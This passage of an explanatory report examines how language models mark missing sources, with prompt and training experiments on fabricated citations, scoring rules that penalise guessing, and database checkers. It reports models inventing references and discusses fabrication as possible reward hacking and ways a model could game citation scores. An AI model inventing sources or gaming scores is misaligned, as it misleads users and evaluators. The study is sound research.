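The instructions are also inconsistent about what each mark means. One table in the original file reserves "[CITATION NEEDED]" for a paper that may not exist and uses a placeholder for a real paper whose record the model cannot download. But the comment beside the LaTeX key tells the user to check that the citation exists. In the Hermes version, failure at any step produces "[CITATION NEEDED]". A paper that was found in two databases but does not support the claim would get the same mark as a paper found nowhere. The user would need to replace the unsupportive paper, but might find the missing one with a better search.

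### An author and a year inside the placeholder

A more serious weakness of the LaTeX key is that it contains an author and a year, which may both be guesses. The file's second example is `PLACEHOLDER_smith2023_verify`. If the model has found a real paper and only failed to download its record, these details are probably right. But Orchestra Research also allows a placeholder when the model only thinks a paper on some topic exists. The model then has no author or year for the key, and the pattern encourages it to supply them. It is likely to produce a surname common in the field and a recent year, as it would when inventing a full reference.

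The year is an especially poor choice to include in a key. In Niimi's study, the year was hardly more reliable for famous papers than for obscure ones, although he tested full references rather than keys.

A placeholder with a wrong name can do more harm than one with no name. Suppose the lecturer searches for "Smith 2023 compiler errors" and finds a real paper by a different Smith on how students read error messages. Because the surname, year and rough topic match, the lecturer may take it for the paper the model meant and cite it. The reference would pass an existence check but wouldn't support the claim, because the paper doesn't cover how often beginners forget a semicolon.

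The wording of the note can reinforce this mistake. "Could not verify Smith et al. 2023" suggests that the paper exists and only the check failed. The correct status is "unresolved", which means the check neither found the source nor showed that it was fabricated. "No match found for a paper recalled as Smith, 2023" would be more accurate.

A model can reasonably pass on a candidate source if it has evidence like that in the agreement filter example, where withholding the eight candidates would have deprived the user of seven good leads. But it can name the candidate in a labelled note instead of in the citation key. LaTeX accepts almost any unique label as a key, so `PLACEHOLDER_compiler_error_counts` would work as well as `PLACEHOLDER_smith2023_verify`. The first would also show a co-author what to look for.

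### Marks that do not appear on the printed page

A mark for a missing source can be clear in the LaTeX file but missing from the PDF, which is the version most people read. If the bibliography file has no entry for a citation key such as "smith2023", LaTeX prints a question mark in place of the citation. Someone editing the LaTeX file sees the key, but someone reading the PDF sees only "?", which could also result from a typing error. LaTeX does not print comments, so a reminder to verify the citation does not appear in the PDF if it is written as a comment.

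If the model or a co-author adds an entry for Smith under that key, the PDF shows a normal reference instead of the question mark. The Hermes version includes a script that warns about citation keys missing from the bibliography file, but the new entry would stop that warning too.

*Paper Write*, another instruction file for drafting conference papers, puts the mark only in the bibliography file, so it never appears in the PDF. The model looks for each reference record in DBLP and then in Crossref. If neither has it, the model may keep the entry with the comment "[VERIFY]". Anyone who reads only the PDF, such as a supervisor, sees a complete reference with no sign that it is unverified.

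The same file has a better-worded mark for missing experiments. When a paper plan calls for a result the authors do not have, the model inserts "DATA_NEEDED", an identifier and a description of the missing material, such as a table comparing versions of a method. It must take the identifier and description from an earlier report and may not make the description sound more confident. The same format would suit a missing source.

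The HTML comment that *Paper Write* uses to hide this mark does not work in LaTeX, however. It is meant to keep the mark invisible in the PDF but easy to find by text search, but LaTeX ignores only what follows a per cent sign. LaTeX would therefore try to print the mark, and the underscore in "DATA_NEEDED" would cause an error. Orchestra Research lists both stray HTML and unescaped underscores among the common mistakes that language models make in LaTeX.

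The files also use "[VERIFY]" differently. In *Paper Write*, it marks a reference that the databases could not confirm. In the Hermes version, it marks a factual claim, such as a number in the results, that the model cannot trace to its source. A research group that used both would have to work out from the context whether to check a reference or a factual claim.

### What a clear mark contains

The failures above suggest four features of a clear mark. It is placed at the claim, so that copying the sentence also copies the mark. It adds no unchecked detail that could be mistaken for part of a citation. A single text search finds every mark of its kind. It also describes what would fill the gap, because the person who fills it may not have written the sentence. The table compares the forms on these points.

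| Form | At the claim | No unchecked details | Found by text search | Says what would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Described gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unverified candidate | Yes | No | Yes, if the label is fixed | Partly |
| Separate list | Only a number | No | In the list | Partly |
| General warning | No | No | No | No |
| Orchestra Research's LaTeX key | Yes | No | In the source file only | Partly |
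| "[VERIFY]" in the bibliography file | No | No | In that file only | No |

"Partly" means the mark gives the user something to look up but no description of the evidence the claim needs. The entries are based on how the forms are built, not on tests with readers. A study of what people remember or do after reading each form could change the ranking, especially for unverified candidates.

A text search finds every mark only if they share the same wording. Orchestra Research's original file uses "[CITATION NEEDED]", "[PLACEHOLDER - VERIFY]" and keys that begin with PLACEHOLDER. A search for "placeholder" misses the first, and a search for "citation needed" misses the other two, so a user who tries only one may think the draft is finished. Every mark should therefore begin with the same words, with any description after them.

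In LaTeX, the mark should also appear in the PDF. An author can define a command for this at the top of the source file:

`\newcommand{\sourceneeded}[1]{\textbf{[SOURCE NEEDED: #1]}}`

When the model lacks a source for a claim, it writes a command such as `\sourceneeded{counts of error types in compiler logs}` after the claim. The description appears in bold in the PDF, where a search for "source needed" finds it.

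Describing a gap lengthens the text. The description in the lecturer's paragraph adds fourteen words to a nine-word sentence, and a page with a dozen of these would be hard to read. A draft with many gaps may work better with a short description at each claim and a fuller list at the end of the same file. The list can hold the candidate sources and the searches already made, with their results. The short description still makes the gap clear if someone copies the paragraph without the list.

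The description should also allow for the possibility that no source exists. "Source needed" implies that the claim is sound, and a user who accepts this may cite the closest paper they find, even if it doesn't support the claim. If the model cannot support a claim at all, the mark could read "[source needed: counts of error types in compiler logs; remove the claim if none supports it]".

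## Prompts, training and scoring that lead a model to leave a gap

A model that can recognise a doubtful reference and write a placeholder may still invent the reference. Whether it does depends on the instructions in the prompt, the behaviour rewarded in training and how developers score its answers.

The evidence on prompts, training and scoring is indirect, because none of the experiments in this section included an instruction to put placeholders in a draft. The closest one used a prompt that allowed the model to output that it was not certain a source exists.

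### Prompts that ask for a fixed number of references

A prompt that asks for exactly five references doesn't allow the model to leave a gap. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, measured how often models give real references under prompts of this kind. They asked four models 144 questions about the evidence for various claims, in fields from software engineering to the humanities, and had them answer from memory, with no search tool. Each model answered every question under five different prompts, which produced 2,880 answers and 17,443 references in total.

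The baseline prompt asked for one academic paragraph with exactly five references. The dated prompt also limited the references to a range of publication years, typically five years long and always ending in 2025. The survey prompt asked for an overview of related work in three or four categories, with eight references. The non-disclosure prompt asked for five references and told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, a rule meant to imitate those of commercial writing assistants. The combined prompt included all these requirements and asked for eight references.

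Software then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases. The table gives the share that matched a real work.

| Model | Baseline | Dated | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

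The true shares are probably a little higher, because the software left between 36% and 61% of the references unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of these by hand and found that 4 were real and 16 were fabricated. They could not classify the other 15.

The dated prompt reduced accuracy more than any other single change. The models still followed the instructions on dates and number of references. At most 2.6% of their references fell outside the required years, and Claude Sonnet still gave five references per answer, although only about 0.6 of them on average matched a real work. Under the combined prompt, GPT-4o gave more than seven references per answer and produced a matching one about once in every 27 answers.

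As Zhao, Tang and Qian describe them, none of the five prompts let the model leave out a reference or mark it as missing. The software accepted lists shorter than the prompt required, but the models seldom returned one. The experiment shows what models do when the instructions rule out a gap, as does GhostCite, which did not accept an empty list.

Asking for more references can also produce more real ones. Claude Sonnet averaged about 1.9 matching references per answer under the baseline prompt and 3.8 under the survey prompt. The model could evidently cite more real works than the baseline prompt allowed, although the survey prompt also asked for a different kind of text. Unmatched references rose too, from about 3.1 to 4.2 per answer. A prompt that asked for "up to eight" references would let the model include the real ones without requiring it to reach eight.

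*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. The comparison is small, but the pattern is plausible. If the lecturer's prompt doesn't mention sources, the model can write that missing semicolons cause many compilation failures and cite nothing. The paragraph then contains no false reference, but nothing in it shows that the claim needs a source.

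### Prompts that let the model say it has no source

Giving a model an explicit alternative to citing a source considerably reduces invented sources, at least in open models of moderate size. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of such models on 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third had a well-known source, a third had a real but rarely cited source, and a third had no correct source. For the last group, he searched databases for similar titles to make sure no real source would fit.

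Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, another asked for at least two academic citations, and a third asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The fourth told the model that if it was not certain a source existed, it should "say so plainly rather than guessing". The table gives the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation under three of these prompts.

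| Questions | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Little-cited source | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| No correct source | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

The permission helped most on questions with no correct source, where a gap is the right answer. The rate there fell by 41 percentage points compared with the question alone. (Naboulsi's commentary gives the largest drop to the little-cited sources, but his own figures show 21 points for those.)

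The extra sentence allowing uncertainty prevented many false citations, but the models also gave fewer real ones. With the question alone, 67.7% of answers cited something, compared with 31.9% when the prompt allowed uncertainty. Excluding answers with a fabricated citation, the shares were roughly 34% and 21%. Among answers that cited something, the share containing a fabrication fell from about half to about a third.

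It is unclear how many models used the permission to admit that they had no source. Naboulsi reports an abstention rate of 41.24% over all prompts, but this is the share of answers with no citation, whether or not the lack of a source is acknowledged. The effect also varied considerably between models. The permission came without a request for citations, so the experiment does not cover the lecturer's case, in which the prompt asks for five references and allows fewer.

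Newer and larger models may respond differently. Naboulsi tested only one closed model, and only in a pilot. He cites a study in which prompts that allowed frontier models to give up on hard science problems raised the rate at which they did so from 0% to 27.3%, but that study was about invalid reasoning, not references.

A brief condition in the prompt can also fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

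Some prompts let a model omit a citation without telling it to mark the gap. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of models that answer from a supplied document, uses a prompt that tells the model to cite the document for anything it takes from there and, if the document is irrelevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. This keeps the model from crediting the document with something it does not contain, but the reader sees an ordinary sentence and may not realise that it came from the model's memory. Requiring a placeholder in such sentences would show the reader which ones they are.

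For the lecturer's paragraph, a prompt that avoids these problems might read:

> Write one paragraph on the mistakes beginners make when learning to program. Cite up to five sources, but only those you are at least 75% sure exist and support the claim. If a claim has no such source, write [source needed: the kind of evidence that would support it]. You do not have to reach five.

The instruction sets a maximum instead of a quota, specifies how sure the model should be, and supplies the words to use when the model is less sure than that. The wording is untested, and it works only as well as the model can judge its own references. The similar instruction in Naser's prompt did not stop models from inventing references.

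### What training adds

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They first train it on example answers, then adjust it towards answers that people or automatic scorers prefer, and often finish by rewarding correct results.

Naboulsi compared versions of the same models from before, during and after this process. The share of answers with a fabricated citation rose in all three model families. For OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3.3% in the base version to 48.9% in the finished one. For two sizes of Tülu 3, another open model, it rose from 9.4% to 52.8% and from 9.0% to 40.7%. Most of the increase came in the first stage, when the models learned from example answers.

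Those figures make the base models look more careful than they were, because these models rarely cited anything and Naboulsi counted an answer without a citation as free of fabrication. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version. Among OLMo 2's answers with citations, about 62% contained a fabrication before post-training and 63% after. For the larger Tülu, the share stayed at about 48%. It rose only for the smaller Tülu, from about 44% to 65%. In two of the three families, post-training made the models cite far more often but hardly changed how often the answers with citations contained a fabrication.

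The finished models are also much more responsive to a request for sources. The estimated share of answers with a fabrication, averaged over the post-trained versions, rose from 34% for the question alone to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. A request for a long answer raised it only to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Naboulsi points out that instruction-following could account for the rest, since a model trained to follow instructions and told to give two citations will give two whether or not it has them.

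He also considers whether scoring during training favours answers that look well sourced. To see whether this was plausible, he built a simple scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and how well they followed a standard format. It never checked whether a citation was real. Given pairs of answers from the base and finished versions of OLMo 2, it scored the finished version's answer higher 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scorer was mostly rewarding the number of citations.

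A scorer like that would discourage placeholders, because the lecturer's paragraph with two real references and three gaps would score lower than one with two real references and three invented ones. But Naboulsi built this scorer himself, and his study does not show what developers' scorers reward. To find out whether the reward causes models to invent references, researchers would need to run an experiment that changes the reward during training.

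All these rates are approximate, because a language model with web search made most of the judgements. Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, with no second labeller, and found that the model was right about roughly 80% of the citations it called fabricated and caught 78% of the fabricated ones. The large differences between prompts and between training stages are more reliable than any single percentage.

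The finished models may still contain information they could use to leave a gap. A classifier using the internal states of the smaller Tülu model distinguished the model's real citations from its fabricated ones with an AUC of 0.886. Training would have to teach the model to use such a signal when it writes.

### A score that makes a blank better than a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing, because a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while a blank scores zero. The argument does not depend on how the model works, so it also applies when a model with a search tool finds nothing.

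"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from one to ten, on which an honest "I don't know" may score below a passable answer with invented details. Developers compete on such benchmarks, so a model that leaves blanks will look worse than an otherwise identical one that guesses.

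Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the rule in the prompt. The rule starts from a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. When p equals t, the expected gain from being right equals the expected loss from being wrong.

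If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of a reference can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for citing it. A gap scores 0, so the model should leave the gap. With no penalty, citing the reference would earn an expected 0.6 points, so the model should cite it.

The threshold should reflect the harm that a false reference does. A threshold of t = 0.5, which sets the penalty at 1 point, might suit a reading list that the lecturer will check anyway, while t = 0.9, which raises it to 9 points, would suit a court filing better. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because without it a model cannot match its caution to the task, and no single model will be best for every user.

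The rule as stated allows only an answer or a blank, but a draft can also name an unverified candidate source. Scoring could include candidates by giving them smaller rewards and penalties than finished citations, such as half a point for a real source and a quarter-point loss for a false one. At 60% confidence, a candidate then earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, more than either a gap or a citation. With these values, the model scores best by leaving a gap below 33% confidence, naming a candidate between 33% and about 85%, and citing above that. The values are illustrative, and different ones would move the boundaries.

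A reference should count as right only if it exists and supports the claim. If any real reference earns the point, a model can collect points by citing a famous paper that has little to do with the claim.

Kalai and colleagues show which behaviour the penalty rewards, but they do not train a model with it. The rule can also work only if the model's confidence helps distinguish correct references from wrong ones. A model that is 80% confident in every reference would cite all of them at t = 0.75 and none at t = 0.9.

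### OpenAI's published rules on truthfulness and uncertainty

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does so in its public Model Spec, which ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models and from users. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Hints in the context can also override weaker defaults, such as tone and style.

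Under that rule, the model may not invent references when the lecturer simply asks for five. A novelist who asks for a made-up bibliography has explicitly requested invention, which overrides the truthfulness default. The student who wants six convincing fakes has been just as explicit, so that default alone would not stop the model. Any objection would have to come from another rule, because the fakes would deceive the teacher rather than the student.

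Marking a gap depends on a weaker rule than the one against lying. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version with their rank. "Do not lie" has the same rank as the truthfulness default, while "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, which hints can override. If the current version keeps this order, a request for polished, ready-to-print text might be enough to make the model drop its placeholders, but not enough to justify invented references. The model could then follow both rules by leaving claims unsourced and unmarked, which is how the documents without citation requirements in Davis and Mahmoud's study went wrong.

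A rule that gave marking gaps the same priority as truthfulness would close this loophole. It could require a model that lacks a requested reference to do the rest of the task and mark what is missing.

Models do not always follow written rules. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do, and lists several reasons why they fall short of it, such as training that can lag behind a change in the rules or teach something that contradicts them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, including its defaults on honesty and factual accuracy. The tests are meant to cover as much of the document as possible with a few examples for each part, so they are too broad to show how often a model marks a missing source.

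### What a test of marked gaps should count

A test of the practice needs both claims for which the model knows a source and claims for which it doesn't. Naboulsi's groups of questions come close to this, but he sorted the real sources by citation count, which is only a rough guide to what a given model remembers.

A more direct method is to ask each model for a source several times, with a gap not allowed. If most of its answers name the same real work, and that work supports the claim, the model knows a source. The test then repeats the claims with gaps allowed and counts four outcomes:

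- fabricated references presented as finished citations
- gaps where the model knew a source
- gaps where it knew none
- unverified candidates, and the share of them that are real

The fabrication rate alone is misleading. Suppose a test has 100 claims and a model knows a source for 40 of them. The table compares three ways the model could respond, leaving out candidates for now. The figures are invented for illustration.

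| | Cites every time | Marks every time | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real references | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Fabricated references | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Gaps where it knew a source | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| Gaps where it knew none | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| Fabrications per 100 claims | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Score with no penalty | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −140 | 0 | 16 |

The model that marks every claim gets a perfect score if only fabrications count, but it omits all 40 sources it could have cited correctly. The user could get the same result by typing "[source needed]" after each sentence. The usual scoring, which has no penalty for fabrications, ranks the model with 60 fabrications first. Of the three methods, only scoring with a penalty gives the highest score to the model that chooses between citing a source and marking a gap.

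Even that ranking depends on the threshold. With a penalty of 9 points, the model that chooses scores 34 − 54 = −20 and falls behind the one that marks everything. A user who sets a penalty that high is better off with nothing but gaps than with 6 fabrications among 40 references. A test should report the separate counts as well as the score, because the score alone doesn't show this trade-off.

A model could also improve its scores by labelling every reference as an unverified candidate. If it did this with 100 references, 40 real and 60 invented, it would have no fabrications among its finished citations and no needless gaps, but the user would have to check all 100. Measuring the share of candidates that are real, here 40%, would reveal the problem. That share has to appear beside the number of candidates, because a model that named one real candidate and marked 99 gaps would score 100%.

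A full test would also check whether the references support the claims. Naboulsi meant to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the instructions for his automatic judge excluded that check, and it recorded none. A model that avoided fabrication by citing real but irrelevant papers would have done well in his experiment.

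## Checking academic references against bibliographic databases

When a model names a possible source without verifying it, someone has to check whether the source exists. Software can do much of this work by looking up the reference in bibliographic databases and comparing its details with the closest record. The check takes seconds and leaves the user fewer references to look up by hand.

Researchers have tested database checks on thousands of finished references, but not on drafts with placeholders. These tests measure how well software finds and matches records, so they provide only indirect evidence of how a writing tool should treat placeholders.

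### One candidate from title to label

Suppose a model names from memory the candidate "Atom3d: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions", by Raphael Townshend, Stephan Eismann and eight other authors (NeurIPS, 2021). The reference comes from a real paper, and Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) use it in *CITEANCHOR* as an example of a genuine title with the wrong authors.

The matching method that Zhao, Tang and Qian used in their prompt experiment is an example of how software can check a reference. The software first splits the reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI. If this fails, it labels the reference unresolved. If the reference has a DOI, the software then looks it up in Crossref, which holds publishers' DOI records. It also searches for the title in Semantic Scholar and in Crossref, and takes up to five records from each.

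Each record gets a score for how well it matches the reference:

s = 0.60 · t + 0.20 · a + 0.15 · y + 0.05 · v.

Here t is the title similarity, a is the overlap between the authors' surnames and v is the venue similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The year term y is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they are one year apart and 0 otherwise. The title has the largest weight because it distinguishes papers best.

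The software labels a reference existing if its best record scores at least 0.85, unresolved if the best score is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and fabricated if the best score is below 0.60 or the search returns no record.

For the Atom3d candidate, the closest record is a 2020 preprint with the same title and 13 authors. The titles agree, so t is 1. Only three of the ten cited authors are on the preprint, so a is 0.3 if the overlap means the share of cited surnames that appear in the record. The years are one apart, which gives 0.5, and "NeurIPS" does not match a preprint server, so v is about 0. The score is

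s = 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.075 + 0 = 0.735,

and the candidate is unresolved.

That label is reasonable for a real title with seven wrong authors, but it depends on which record the search returns. If the database also held a 2021 conference version by the same 13 authors, and the search returned it, the year and venue would match too. The score would rise to 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.86, and the software would label the reference "existing".

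This weakness arises because a weighted sum lets a close title match make up for wrong authors. An exact title match adds 0.60, which is enough by itself to avoid the fabricated label. The title measure, the token-set ratio, also ignores word order and normally gives a full score when one title contains every word of the other. GPT-4.1's invented *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives* contains every word of the real *Generative Adversarial Nets*. With the real authors and a year off by at most one, it would score at least 0.875 and pass as existing.

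### How the labels compare with a manual check

To test the software's labels, Zhao, Tang and Qian looked up 100 of the references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP. The table compares the software's labels with their manual ones.

| Software's label | Existing by hand | Unresolved by hand | Fabricated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 |

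The two agreed on 75 references. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is about 33% given how often each label appears in the table. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The "existing" label was the most reliable, with 31 of 32 references confirmed, so the loose title measure did little harm in this sample. Nearly half of the references labeled "unresolved" were fabricated, so that label should worry a user more than its name suggests. Some of these had titles close enough to a real paper's to seem familiar but too different to match.

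These shares depend on which models wrote the references. The four models in the experiment invented many of their citations, especially under prompts that restricted the dates. If a model invented few citations, a larger share of its unresolved references would probably be real works that the databases lack or describe differently.

### Real works that a search does not find

A search can fail even when the reference is real. In their audit of 111 million references, Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly works. They found no match for 4.9%, usually because the source was not an academic work or the software had extracted the title badly. After they removed non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, the share without a match fell to 1.54%, even before they searched Google Scholar.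 Roughly two-thirds of the initial failures therefore came from the search procedure or the type of source.

Databases lack some academic works because each collects only certain kinds. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) search several databases in turn because their coverage differs. Crossref is strong on publishers' records with DOIs, while Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex cover a broader range of work. DBLP covers only computer science. Books, institutional reports, workshop papers and articles in regional or non-English journals may be missing from all of them. The lecturer's claim about missing brackets could rest on a technical report about one university's programming course, a kind of source that a database may lack.

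Language models that check references can wrongly flag very new papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 of them valid. On the main test set, individual checkers wrongly flagged from 4.3% to 70.2% of valid entries. Most of the language models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended, apparently because they treated unfamiliar papers as false.

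With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the false entries, compared with 83.7% from memory, but it also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, up from 41.1%. It flagged more valid entries because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found nothing. In the earlier example of eight candidates, seven of them real, a checker that flagged 47.8% of valid entries would reject about three of the real ones.

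Error rates may be higher in other fields, since almost all the valid entries were papers from major machine learning conferences, which the databases cover well. Even there, only 46% of the valid entries had a DOI, so a missing DOI is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist.

Kim and colleagues also tried reminding the models when their training data ended. This reduced the false alarms on recent papers, mostly because the models gave no verdict. That is little help to a conference that wants a yes or no, but it is the right result in a drafting tool, where a candidate without a verdict stays marked.

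The label should therefore show how certain the check is, as well as what is wrong with the reference. Khajavi and colleagues instead label references as exact, minor error or major error. Their software chose the right label 88.9% of the time on the test portion of a benchmark of 982 physics references. However, every original reference in the benchmark led to a retrievable source, 85% of them on arXiv. Outside such a collection, "major error" would cover both an invented paper and a real report that no database lists.

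The fabricated label in Zhao, Tang and Qian's method has the same problem, because it includes references for which the search found nothing. A drafting tool should reserve that label for references that the evidence contradicts. The invented paper attributed to Luxton-Reilly is an example, because the proceedings contain no article that begins on the cited page. A search that merely finds nothing leaves the candidate unresolved, and the mark should say where the software looked:

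> Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [source needed: counts of error types in compiler logs; recalled from memory: Smith, 2023; no match in DBLP or Crossref, 7 October 2026].

The search date is useful because databases add and correct records, so a search that fails today may succeed in a month. A user who knows which databases the software tried can go straight to a library catalogue or the university's website.

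### CiteAudit and CiteAnchor

Two projects from 2026 test complete checking systems on the same collection of real references. Both count a reference as false if no such work exists or if important details are wrong, as in a reference that lists the wrong authors for Atom3d.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, collected 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from papers and public bibliographic sources. They also built an artificial set of 3,586 correct references and 2,500 that they had altered, for example by replacing a technical term in the title or inventing an author. At least two team members reviewed each reference, and the team dropped those on which the reviewers could not agree. Their tests therefore leave out some of the hardest cases, which a drafting tool would still have to handle.

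CiteAudit's software extracts the details of a reference and first compares them with references it has already verified. If that fails, it searches the web, and then Google Scholar and publishers' pages. At each search stage, a language model judges whether the results match the reference. For academic works, the model's instructions require the title to match word for word, apart from case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. They allow more variation in authors' initials and a gap of up to two years between a preprint and its published version. The strict title rule would catch the invented review of generative adversarial nets that the weighted score let through.

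The comparison with verified references is riskier. CiteAudit accepts a reference immediately if its similarity score against a stored one exceeds 0.92. This saves searches, but a reference with one wrong author could score that high against the correct version.

On the real references, CiteAudit caught 444 of the 467 false ones and wrongly flagged 149 correct ones. Its accuracy was 94.9%, but a program that approved every reference would have scored 86.1%. It is more informative that a quarter of the references CiteAudit flagged were correct.

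Other checkers did much worse on correct references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real one. GPTZero, a commercial service, flagged 17% in the artificial set and 47% in the real one. Correct references were far easier in the artificial set, so it is a poor guide to false alarms in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set resembles real errors because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets, but that comparison leaves out correct references.

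CiteAnchor, the system by Tong and colleagues, first classifies a reference as a paper, a book or a web resource such as a dataset, and searches accordingly. It looks for books in Google Books as well as the scholarly databases, and for web resources it starts at the cited address. It then labels each detail of the reference as a match, a conflict or missing, rather than combining the details into one score. A detail that is absent from the database record is labelled missing and does not count against the reference.

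Fixed rules settled 80% of the references, and a language model judged the rest, with three votes per judgement. Because databases often hold incomplete author lists, CiteAnchor treats an extra author as a conflict only if two independent records show that the name does not belong. For Atom3d, it matched the title to a real work but found that the listed authors conflicted with the record. It flagged the reference and returned the correct record, which is more useful than a score of 0.735.

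The table shows the results on the real references. Tong and colleagues also ran CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they used for CiteAnchor, to compare the two systems fairly.

| System and model | False references caught | Correct references flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, Gemini 3 Flash | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 | 94.9% |
| CiteAudit, GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 of 467 | 120 of 2,889 | 93.3% |
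| CiteAnchor, GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 of 467 | 54 of 2,889 | 95.7% |

When both systems used the same model, CiteAnchor raised fewer false alarms than CiteAudit and missed fewer false references. Compared with CiteAudit's original results, CiteAnchor raised about a third as many false alarms but missed 89 false references, while CiteAudit missed 23.

For a drafting tool, the original CiteAudit result may be the better of the two. A false alarm leaves a mark on a real source, so the user has to search for it, but a false reference that the tool misses loses its mark and looks finished. A reviewer who screens submissions has more reason to avoid false alarms, because each one casts doubt on an honest author.

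CiteAnchor labeled 432 references as fake. Of these, 212 had details that the evidence contradicted, while for the other 220 it had found no matching work. A drafting tool should mark the second group as unresolved instead.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether software can find the work that a false reference was meant to cite. They examined 423 of the false references by hand and matched 252 of them to a real work. In 185 of these, only the author names were wrong. CiteAnchor flagged and proposed a source for 65.9% of the 252, and 95.2% of its proposals were right.

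The other 171 references had no identifiable source, so the correct response was to flag them and propose nothing. CiteAnchor did this for 92.4% of them. The same model with ordinary web search did it for 31.0%, and otherwise accepted the reference or suggested a replacement. A wrong replacement is usually a real paper, so it would pass the next check that the cited paper exists.

Checking all 3,356 references with CiteAnchor cost about $12 in model and search fees, or roughly a third of a cent each. Checking the lecturer's five would cost about two cents.

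### Letting software copy the record

Even after a check has found the right record, a model that types the reference into the bibliography can leave out or change details that the database had right. With a tool Szeider designed for DBLP, the model doesn't type the reference.

The model searches DBLP, picks a record and passes its DBLP key to the software with a short label for use in the text. The software fetches the entry from DBLP, changes only the label and stores the result. Finally, it writes all the stored entries to a bibliography file and returns only the file's location to the model. The model therefore never writes an author's name or a page number. It submits each key right after finding the record, which reduces the risk of getting the key wrong later. If DBLP has no record for a key, the model gets an error message.

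Szeider tested the tool on 104 papers from DBLP, describing each one vaguely, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". These descriptions resemble an unverified candidate that gives a name, a year and a topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to find each paper in three ways, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, software copies the entry |
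|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Searching DBLP was enough to eliminate wrong details in this test, even when the model wrote the entries itself. Copying entries directly from DBLP also made them more complete, because the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages. Unlike searching alone, copying guarantees that any remaining error in the details comes from DBLP, because the model doesn't write the entry.

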